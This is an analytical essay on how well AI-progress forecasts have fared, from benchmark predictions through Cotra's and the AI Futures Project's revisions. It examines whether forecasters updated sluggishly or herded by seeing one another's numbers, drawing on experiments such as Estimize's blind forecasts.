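Resolved forecasts can help explain why timelines shortened. Forecasters may have updated too slowly, or they may have encountered real surprises. If they updated too slowly, they should keep missing in the same direction, even after learning of their earlier misses. Real surprises should produce misses in both directions over many independent questions.

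An analyst can score a numerical forecast by checking where the outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution. If a forecaster is calibrated, about half of outcomes land above their median and one in twenty above their 95th percentile.

### The early misses

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The best score on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had compiled, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%.

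Both results fell in the far upper tails of the forecasts, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. Scores on a video-recognition benchmark also rose somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether AI can recognise images altered to fool it.

Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but does not explain the MATH miss. Lifland, who took part, thought it 90% likely that the actual MATH score, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety for a MATH forecast without that limit, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its distribution for 2026, four years after a model reached that score.

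However, the MATH miss was so large only because Google happened to release Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' main mistake was giving too little probability to a sudden jump.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced more misses in the same direction. It had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have since resolved. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI outcomes, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

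| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models helped with all four outcomes, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. Even with correlation, all four together cannot be more likely than the least likely one, so the chance was at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' numbers and 8.6% on the experts'. The experts could plausibly have been unlucky, but the superforecasters were probably too sceptical.

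The same tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress did not come from a general reluctance to expect change. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, individual participants did no better than a simple algorithm that extended existing trends.

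### Closer forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. The website AI Digest ran a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people answered, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The research organisation Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
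|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
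| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, so the combined median was nearly right.

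Respondents could also give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the outcome. On RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, about 87% of these ranges contained it, so they were slightly too wide. The figure was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue.

The respondents were much more bullish about AI than the tournament's superforecasters. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved.

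The AI Futures Project can also estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario *AI 2027*, because each prediction in it has a date. For example, the scenario had leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, about six months after publication, or roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

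By the end of 2025, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, which the project preferred. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the average to 75%, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule.

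In August 2026, the project put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of predictions, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the old ones about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The scenario had predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Among the newer predictions, the scenario was right that AI would automate much of coding by early 2026 but wrong that China would have merged its AI projects by the middle of the year.

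The forecasters' median dates were later than the scenario's, so a pace below 100% does not show that they were biased towards fast progress. The grades are also provisional, since METR's November report led the group to reverse its August verdict on how much AI contributes to research speed.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have so far been too conservative. In January, she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave 20%. When she scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had already finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably produced a passable visual novel (a simple story-based game). Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had met the one on publishing original mathematics "in spirit", though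 it might not yet write the paper well enough, and it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. However, scoring forecasts before their deadlines favours that conclusion, because successes can be counted as soon as they happen, while failures cannot be counted until the deadline passes.

### Benchmarks, money and attention

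Many people believe that AI exceeds expectations on benchmarks but falls short of them in the real world. An earlier set of Metaculus forecasts fits this view. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though by no more than chance could explain. When Prieto pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled out and the forecasts showed no overall bias.

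Revenue in 2025 did not follow the pattern. The survey's respondents expected $16 billion, about half the actual figure. Their starting point was out of date because it used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. But even tripling the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

Forecasters with more aggressive expectations missed on revenue in both directions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion forecast in *AI 2027*. But by June 2026, AI revenue was well behind the path to about $100 billion a year that Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched in a 2024 essay, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*.

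The most consistent error in the other direction has been overestimating public attention to AI. The survey's median was about three times too high, and Cotra's forecast was also too high. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project called its forecast of public attention its "biggest predictive error". It suspects it chose a poor measure, since AI seems to its staff to be a much bigger topic than a year earlier. A commenter replied that people who work on AI are badly placed to judge this, because they mostly hear from others who care about it.

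Kokotajlo's group also considered whether to count public attention when using the scenario's pace to forecast AGI. Including it lowers the measured pace and lengthens the forecast timeline, even though public inattention does not slow AI progress. This seems a good reason to leave attention out of a timeline, but it still matters for a p(doom) that depends on how governments and voters respond.

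Forecasts about dangerous capabilities were mixed. Survey respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of several risks during 2025. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also rose, though respondents had given that only a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training.

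### Which questions do people ask, and which do they remember?

A forecast of a record score can miss by much more in one direction than in the other. A record score cannot fall, so the best MATH score could not drop below 6.9%. The forecast of 12.7% could therefore have been at most 5.8 points too high, but up to 87.3 points too low. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would make a few very large underestimates, balanced by many small overestimates. Comparing the sizes of the misses would make them look biased, so percentiles are a better test.

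Large misses are also the ones people remember. Accounts of how AI surprised forecasters tend to cite MATH and the Olympiad, and few mention the altered images on which progress was slower than expected. An advance that fails to arrive on time makes less news, so the famous surprises are mostly cases where AI did better than expected.

Lists of bold predictions have the opposite problem. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Each prediction names an event and a deadline, so a miss usually means that the event did not happen in time. The list leaves out advances that its writers never thought to predict, and because it gives no probabilities, readers can't tell whether the writers were overconfident.

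The choice of measure matters too. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark questions were about AI progress at all. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others concerned counts of papers over six months, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Cotra admits to a bias in the other direction, because she chose tasks that were easy to specify and AI tends to be better at those.

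So far, accuracy on these questions has been of little use in judging who is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected them later.

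### Did forecasters learn from their misses?

In July 2022, weeks after the MATH surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score by that date was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). These are only two outcomes, but both were well within the range he expected.

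Hypermind's forecasters had the same feedback. Their forecast was good on MATH but far too low on MMLU for a second year. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that their MMLU median of 72.5% was too low, since combining two existing models would give about 74.2%. A participant suggested that some might have been old forecasts that nobody had updated.

The tournament's superforecasters also corrected too little. Before they took account of Minerva, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, a level that AI passed by mid-2023. They raised their forecasts before the tournament ended, but still gave the eventual outcome only a 9.3% chance. They had reason to raise them further. One participant called Steinhardt's results "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Another team cited AI's record of "reaching milestones faster than expected" in notes that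 Hadshar quotes in a summary of the tournament. This is the best evidence in the record that some forecasters updated too slowly.

By 2025, errors in benchmark forecasts were smaller and fell in both directions, at least among people who followed AI closely. Part of the improvement came from forecasting over shorter periods. In early 2025, for example, 15 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of November 2025 for a publicly available language model to win Olympiad gold. They were much closer than the 2022 superforecasters, but they were forecasting months ahead rather than years.

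The remaining errors have also changed direction. Cotra felt that she had underestimated benchmark progress in earlier years, though she had recorded no clear predictions. In 2025 she overestimated it on nearly every benchmark in the survey. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest METR time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from just under five. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for her 2025 errors would have made them even less accurate.

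## Do forecasters move together because they see one another's numbers?

Most of the AI forecasters who revised their timelines lengthened them in 2025 and shortened them in the first months of 2026. They were following the same events, but they also read one another's forecasts. Four things can make forecasts move together.

- Shared news: several people see the same evidence, and each changes their mind because of it.
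- Deference: a forecaster moves towards a colleague's number because the colleague probably knows something they don't.
- Anchoring: a number on the screen pulls a forecaster's estimate towards it by more than the information in it justifies.
- Reputational herding: a forecaster publishes a number closer to the crowd's than the one they believe, because being wrong alone is more embarrassing than being wrong in company.

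A forecaster can react to shared news and defer to colleagues while remaining coherent. But anchoring and reputational herding can delay part of a warranted revision, which makes later revisions predictable.

### How copying can hide information

In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence because of what others have already announced. Suppose forecasters take turns announcing whether they expect AI to reach some milestone by 2030. Each starts at 50% and has run a private test that gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own test.

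1. The first forecaster's test points to yes, so they announce yes.
2. The second forecaster's test also points to yes, so they announce yes.
3. The third forecaster's test points to no. But they can tell that the first two tests pointed to yes, so they put the chance of yes at 67% and announce yes.
4. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have announced yes whatever their test showed. They therefore learn nothing from the third announcement and face the same choice the third did.

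When the first two forecasters both announce yes, everyone after them does too, and there is a one-in-five chance that they are all wrong. If 100 forecasters had pooled their tests, the majority result would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A reader who treated the first ten announcements as independent would be 99.9% sure of yes, when the right credence is 80%.

The cascade depends on forecasters announcing only yes or no. If they gave exact probabilities, the first would say 67%, the second 80% and the third 67%, and the drop would show everyone that the third test had pointed to no. AI forecasters who publish probabilities are therefore less prone to cascades, but only if readers can tell which evidence each forecast already includes.

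### Can an average drift if nobody makes a mistake?

An average forecast can drift predictably even if the forecasters are all rational and never see one another's numbers. Suppose that many forecasters start with a mean date of 2050 for AGI, and that the true date is 2030. Each then receives a series of private signals, which scatter independently around 2030. Each signal is as precise as the forecaster's starting estimate, so a forecaster gives the two equal weight. After n signals, the average forecast is

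(2050 + n × 2030)/(n + 1).

The average moves to 2040 after one signal, about 2037 after two and 2035 after three. Someone who saw the first fall, of ten years, could predict that the average would keep falling.

No individual could predict their own next revision this way. A forecaster whose first signal is 2036 moves their forecast to 2043 and expects the next signal to be 2043 on average, because they don't know that other people's signals average 2030.

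If the forecasters saw that their average forecast was 2040, they could work out the average of their signals. Everyone started at 2050 and gave their signal half the weight, so the signals must average 2030, and the forecasters should move straight to that date. A forecaster who copied the displayed 2040 would move only halfway from 2050 to 2030.

The drift also depends on the signals being private. If all the forecasters had read the same report pointing to 2030, each would move to 2040 and the average should stay there until new evidence arrived. Before extrapolating a fall in AI timelines, a reader would therefore need to know how much of it came from public news, such as a benchmark result, and how much from evidence that only some forecasters had seen.

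Economic forecasts behave much like the example with private signals. *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2008) tracked average forecasts after shocks to the economy. The averages adjusted only partly at first, and their errors took between six months and a year to halve. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) found the same kind of slow adjustment in US and international data, among professional forecasters and other groups.

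Published forecasts can also lag behind what forecasters believe. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that professional forecasters tend to leave their inflation forecasts unchanged for a while and then make large revisions. AI forecasters may do this too. The AI Futures Project did not publish its second-quarter update for 2026 until August, partly because its staff had been busy with other publications. If several forecasters wait for a convenient moment to publish, their revisions can look simultaneous even if they changed their minds months apart.

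### What happens when people see others' estimates?

Experiments can separate the effect of seeing other people's numbers from the effect of news. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions five times each, including how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

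Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. When they saw others' estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer was more often near the edge of the group's range, yet the students became more confident. Their estimates did not converge when they saw nothing, and no other information arrived between rounds, so seeing the numbers must have caused the convergence.

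When people discuss their reasons, their estimates can become more accurate as they converge. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) ran a similar experiment in which groups of 8 to 10 students could also discuss their reasons online for 90 seconds. The groups' second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of 16 questions, and their estimates converged on more than 80% of the questions. Students who worked alone did not improve on any. Convergence therefore happens both when people learn from one another and when they merely copy.

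In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that whether social influence helps a group depends partly on how its members' initial estimates are distributed.

The best evidence from real forecasts comes from Estimize, a website where users predict company earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) reports a 2015 experiment in which the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users. Da and Huang matched each forecast made "blind" in this way with one made within 24 hours of it by someone who could see the others, and compared the two groups on 103 earnings announcements.

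People who could see others' forecasts were more accurate individually, but the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the forecasts made by people who could see others' in 62 of the 103 cases. If the two averages were equally good, the chance of the blind average doing better in 62 or more cases would be about 2% by a simple sign test, though Da and Huang report a much smaller probability.

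In a pilot covering 13 companies, the blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as the others became visible. The average of their original forecasts was more accurate than the average of their revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The differences were often tiny. For Apple, the original average missed earnings per share by 7.44 cents and the revised average by 7.45.

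Individuals can improve while their average gets worse. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and two forecasters say 2030 and 2050. Each is wrong by ten years, but their average is exactly right. If they talk and both settle on 2045, each is wrong by five years, and so is their average. In general, the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their forecasts. On Estimize, seeing other forecasts reduced the variance by more than it reduced the individuals' average squared error.

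Da and Huang also found that early errors were more likely to last when more of the later forecasters had looked at the existing forecasts. The most influential users, whose forecasts others viewed most, were no more accurate than anyone else, but the average tended to follow them. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding existing forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Its average beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the switch.

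Close agreement outside an experiment is harder to interpret. *Experts' earning forecasts* reports that analysts' errors are about ten times as large as their disagreements for S&P index companies, and about seven times for EU companies. The paper takes this as strong evidence that analysts herd, perhaps because they fear for their careers. But a hidden loss at a company could surprise every analyst equally, making their errors much larger than their disagreements even if none of them had seen another's forecast.

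Prominent AI forecasters agree much less closely, as the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts shows. So reputation does not seem to be moving the whole field towards one number, though it could still have that effect within a group of colleagues.

### What does Metaculus show its forecasters?

Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not "ground" or bias later ones, according to its *FAQ*. It then shows the prediction to everyone except users who choose to hide it. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) reports that forecasters can see the community's median and quartiles as they enter their own predictions.

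Scoring systems can reward forecasters for copying the community. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued that under the points system Metaculus then used, a new user who always copied the community median could reach the top 100 within months. They warned that copying would make the community prediction "sticky", because people who copy without thinking rarely return to update.

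Metaculus has since abandoned those points, but in a 2023 discussion of *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard*, its staff agreed that constantly copying the community prediction would still earn a high score on one of the new measures. They said that hiding the prediction at first reduced the problem "somewhat". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site also has "spot" scores, which normally count only the forecast a user has in place when the community prediction first appears. Copying that prediction once it appears cannot improve such a score.

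There is little evidence that copying has much effect on Metaculus. In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon examined 626 resolved yes-or-no questions. If later forecasters were increasingly copying the median, the range covered by the middle half of forecasts should have narrowed as more people joined. It barely narrowed, from about 22 percentage points with four forecasters to 21 with 32. Successive moves in the median were also uncorrelated. However, a commenter with access to individual forecasts found that people tend to predict the median, even after accounting for their preference for multiples of five.

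These results may not apply to the AGI questions. Dillon excluded questions that lasted more than a year or asked for a date, and used only the first quarter of each question's lifetime. Someone who returns to an AGI question years after it opened will see the community's date before revising their own. Metaculus now withdraws old forecasts automatically, but by default only after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is three years for a question that stays open for thirty. Old forecasts could therefore slow the community's reaction to news even if nobody copied anyone else.

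### Do AI forecasters defer to one another?

Kokotajlo has described deferring to colleagues on one estimate. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers and how quickly the extra speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's median estimate was five months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

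This concerned only one input to his timeline. Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. In the project's simplest model, the extra speed (the factor minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months at five months per doubling, or 15 months at 3.5. If he would otherwise have used the surveys' figure of 3.5 months, deferring moved the model's date about six months later.

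Kokotajlo may have been reasonable to defer to Lifland, since Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. But his forecast is therefore not fully independent of Lifland's. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate by Greenblatt of how much AI was speeding up AI research. A reader who treats all three as separate sources counts some judgments more than once.

Accepting a colleague's argument is different from accepting their number. Lifland and Jurkovic made an argument that helped lengthen Kokotajlo's timeline in 2025, and he could check it himself. Forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's November report without seeing the redacted evidence were responding to shared news, but that response was partly deference.

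The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI shrank from 31 years in 2021 to five at the end of 2024, almost entirely because Lifland's date moved. Lifland may have deferred to Kokotajlo, or the evidence may have favoured Kokotajlo's view. After that, the gap stayed between about three and five years while both dates moved later and then earlier. If they had mainly been copying each other, the gap should have kept shrinking, so their reacting to the same news better explains the recent moves. But the same pattern could also appear if both deferred to the same third person.

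### How much evidence is in ten revisions?

Suppose ten forecasters all move their AGI dates earlier, and half the variance in each revision's error comes from a mistake they share, such as trusting the same flawed survey. Averaging the ten revisions nearly eliminates their separate errors but leaves the shared mistake untouched. If ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, n equally reliable forecasters provide as much information as

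n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In this example ρ is 0.5, so the ten are worth about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters that 10 are worth | Independent forecasters that 100 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the correlation is high, recruiting more forecasters barely helps. Ten people reacting to the same news at least give a reader ten interpretations of it, but only one if nine of them copied the tenth.

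To tell whether forecasters are copying one another or reacting to the same news, a researcher would need to know when each person changed their forecast and what they had seen by then. Forecasters who copy an influential peer should move after that person publishes, even in a week without news, while those reacting to news should move after it comes out, whether or not anyone influential has published.

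Shared errors can also reveal copying. The Google DeepMind paper, for example, repeated Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet error, which could not have come from independent evidence. If an influential forecaster corrected a bug in their model, a researcher could also check whether other forecasters then revised their dates by a similar amount.

Forecasters can make copying easier to detect by publishing their inputs. In its August update, the AI Futures Project described its forecasters' reactions to an early evaluation of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing promising research. Lifland raised two of his inputs, and the results also influenced Halstead's inputs. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because one was already higher than his colleagues' and the other was very similar to theirs. Readers could not have told from the final dates alone which of them had responded to the evaluation.

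The most direct test would be an experiment like the one on Estimize. Metaculus could hide the community prediction on its AGI questions from a random half of returning users and ask for their forecasts before and after revealing it. If the two halves gave similar dates after the next major AI release, news would be the main reason they moved together. If the dates were much closer together among users who could see the community prediction, seeing it would explain some of the agreement.

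## What would steady drift reveal about how the estimates were formed?

A forecast can drift steadily in one direction because the forecaster was slow to accept evidence, because the model contains one wrong number, because several real surprises came in a row, or because the forecaster reasoned soundly about a question on which most news was likely to point the same way. The direction of the revisions seldom shows which of these is the cause.

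### Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus

In April 2022, Metaculus's median forecast for the first weakly general AI system shifted to a date about five years sooner. Yudkowsky commented that a slightly better Bayesian makes the same change years before others, then spends life watching them "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus forecasters would do better by predicting what Metaculus would forecast in three years. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both chat and play video games. The median moved earlier by about the same amount again, and Yudkowsky said the news had not changed his own view.

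In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that Yudkowsky had published no forecast that anyone could compare with Metaculus's. A track record needs enough numerical forecasts to rule out luck, all made in advance and about events clear enough that people will agree whether they happened. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always warns of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls.

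Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April remark had implied that Metaculus would move again within three years, and he counted the May revision as a "successful advance prediction". Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. A third, artifex, thought the prediction was too easy, because most Metaculus users would also have expected the median to fall by five years at some point within three years. These dates were volatile. Metaculus's median for general AI moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later fell to March 2038.

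One of Yudkowsky's forecasts can be scored. He gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. AI reached that level in 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability Christiano had, the result counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, though Christiano had expected the result of a single bet to be mostly noise.

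Even a long series of apparent successes can mislead. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90%. An overconfident forecaster says 99% on all of them, and nine of the ten events happen. On those nine questions, the crowd moves towards the forecaster as evidence comes in, so the forecaster seems to have been ahead nine times out of ten. But the one miss adds more to the forecaster's error than the nine successes save, so their average squared error, added up over "yes" and "no", is 0.196, compared with 0.180 for the crowd.

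The best defence of Yudkowsky in the discussion came from Zack M. Davis, a commenter. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Davis suggested that this convinced Yudkowsky that deep learning works, while Metaculus users weren't convinced until they saw the new systems of 2022. Kokotajlo agreed that Gato should not have changed anyone's forecast much, since it combined components researchers had already published. He also said that Yudkowsky barely had a track record, and that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus.

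David Johnston explained why Gato had moved his forecast on the question from 2034 to 2026. The question required one system to do several unrelated things, and Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build one, so AI might have had all the required abilities for years before the question resolved. Gato removed that doubt. If other users reasoned the same way, they were partly revising their expectations about what researchers would choose to build, and someone who had judged deep learning correctly in 2016 could still have needed to make that revision.

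### How much does a run of revisions prove?

Suppose a critic names a direction in advance, and a forecaster's next eight revisions all go that way. The table compares three explanations, using illustrative chances for each revision.

| Explanation | Chance that each revision goes that way | Chance of eight in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric random walk | 50% | 0.4% |
| Honest skew | 80% | 17% |
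| Sluggish updating | 90% | 43% |

The run is strong evidence against the symmetric walk, because it is about 43 times more likely under skew. It is only weak evidence for sluggishness over skew, because it is only about 2.6 times more likely under sluggishness. A reader who began with equal credence in all three explanations should end with less than 1% on the symmetric walk, 28% on skew and 71% on sluggishness.

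Even that modest evidence for sluggishness depends on the figures chosen. Honest skew can make each revision 95% likely to go the same way, for example when a deadline approaches and nothing happens. The run would then have a 66% chance under skew and would be evidence for skew over sluggishness. With the figures in the table, it would take 26 revisions in a row in the same direction, or more than six years of quarterly updates, to favour sluggishness by 20 to 1.

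The sizes of the revisions are more informative. If honest skew makes each revision 80% likely to be a rise, about one revision in five should be a fall, and the falls should be four times as large as the rises on average. Sluggish updating does not require such large reversals. Eight rises in a row, each with an 80% chance, can multiply a coherent credence by at most about six, so skew of that strength could not fully explain a forecaster's move from 2% to 20% in eight such steps.

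Lewis also suggests looking at calibration. A sluggish forecaster's first forecasts on each question may be well calibrated, while later ones become steadily more underconfident because evidence accumulates faster than the forecaster absorbs it. Lewis guesses that weak forecasters more often have the opposite faults, overconfidence and overreaction to recent news.

AI forecasts rarely move in the same direction eight times in a row. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). When the forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, the group subtitled its update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

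### What does each explanation predict?

The possible causes of drift leave different traces.

| Cause | What the record should look like |
|---|---|
| Sluggish updating | Revisions continue in the same direction when there is little news |
| Discounting abstract arguments until a system can be seen | Large revisions follow demonstrations, even of abilities that published research already implied |
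| Reluctance to state unusual numbers | Published numbers lag behind private ones and move after other people's have moved |
| A wrong input to a model | Everyone who relies on the input misses in the same direction, and the drift stops once they correct it |
| Real surprise | The forecaster had given the news a low probability, and over many surprises the misses fall on both sides |

The reaction to Gato fits the second row on Kokotajlo's account but is closer to the last row on Johnston's. A record of dates and medians could not show which account is right, because it would not include anyone's reasons.

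Reluctance is hard to detect because forecasters' private estimates leave no record. But forecasters do face pressure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that when he argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many people accused him of believing AI companies' hype. Yudkowsky has avoided giving dates for other reasons, fearing that stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions" and that short timelines would harm people's mental health. He conceded, though, that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050.

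Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how hard it can be to tell sluggishness from surprise. Her median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, only slightly above the just under 20 hours implied by the trend since 2019. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she guessed the figure would exceed 100 hours. Her January forecast looks sluggish because it allowed so little for faster progress. But she had overestimated most benchmarks the year before, which was a reason for caution, and the measurement that changed her mind was very uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

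### Why might the same person overreact and underreact?

Augenblick and colleagues measured how much people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In their experiment, a computer chose either a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. The decks contained different proportions of diamonds and spades. The 500 participants each saw one card and stated the probability that each deck had been chosen.

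When the card favoured one deck only slightly, participants behaved as if it were about twice as informative as it was. When it was strong evidence, they moved too little. The switch came at a card that should have taken them from 50% to 64%. If S is the strength of the evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds it provides, participants acted on average as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76.

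Suppose a forecaster with a p(doom) of 10% makes the same mistake. They raise their estimate to 10.8% after a minor report that should raise it to 10.4%, but only to about 36% after a major discovery that should raise it to 50%. If they slowly make up the missing 14 points over the following year, their estimate will drift upwards, even though they overreact to minor news. In another part of the experiment, participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards. A forecaster with the same habit would be slow to combine several independent signs of faster progress.

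Card draws are very different from AI risk, and the evidence from markets is more mixed. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much until about two weeks before the options expired. At long range, most news is weak evidence about the outcome, so overreaction was the main error. AI timelines are also long-range forecasts, extending decades ahead, or at least they were until recently. If AI forecasters make the same errors as the markets, their forecasts should swing back and forth more than the evidence warrants and move too little mainly after rare, decisive news.

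### How did one input delay Cotra's 2020 forecast?

Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, is the best-documented case of a wrong model input. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much computation developers would need to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when they would have that much. Scott Alexander traces what went wrong in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a 2025 analysis by John Crox that used data from Epoch AI.

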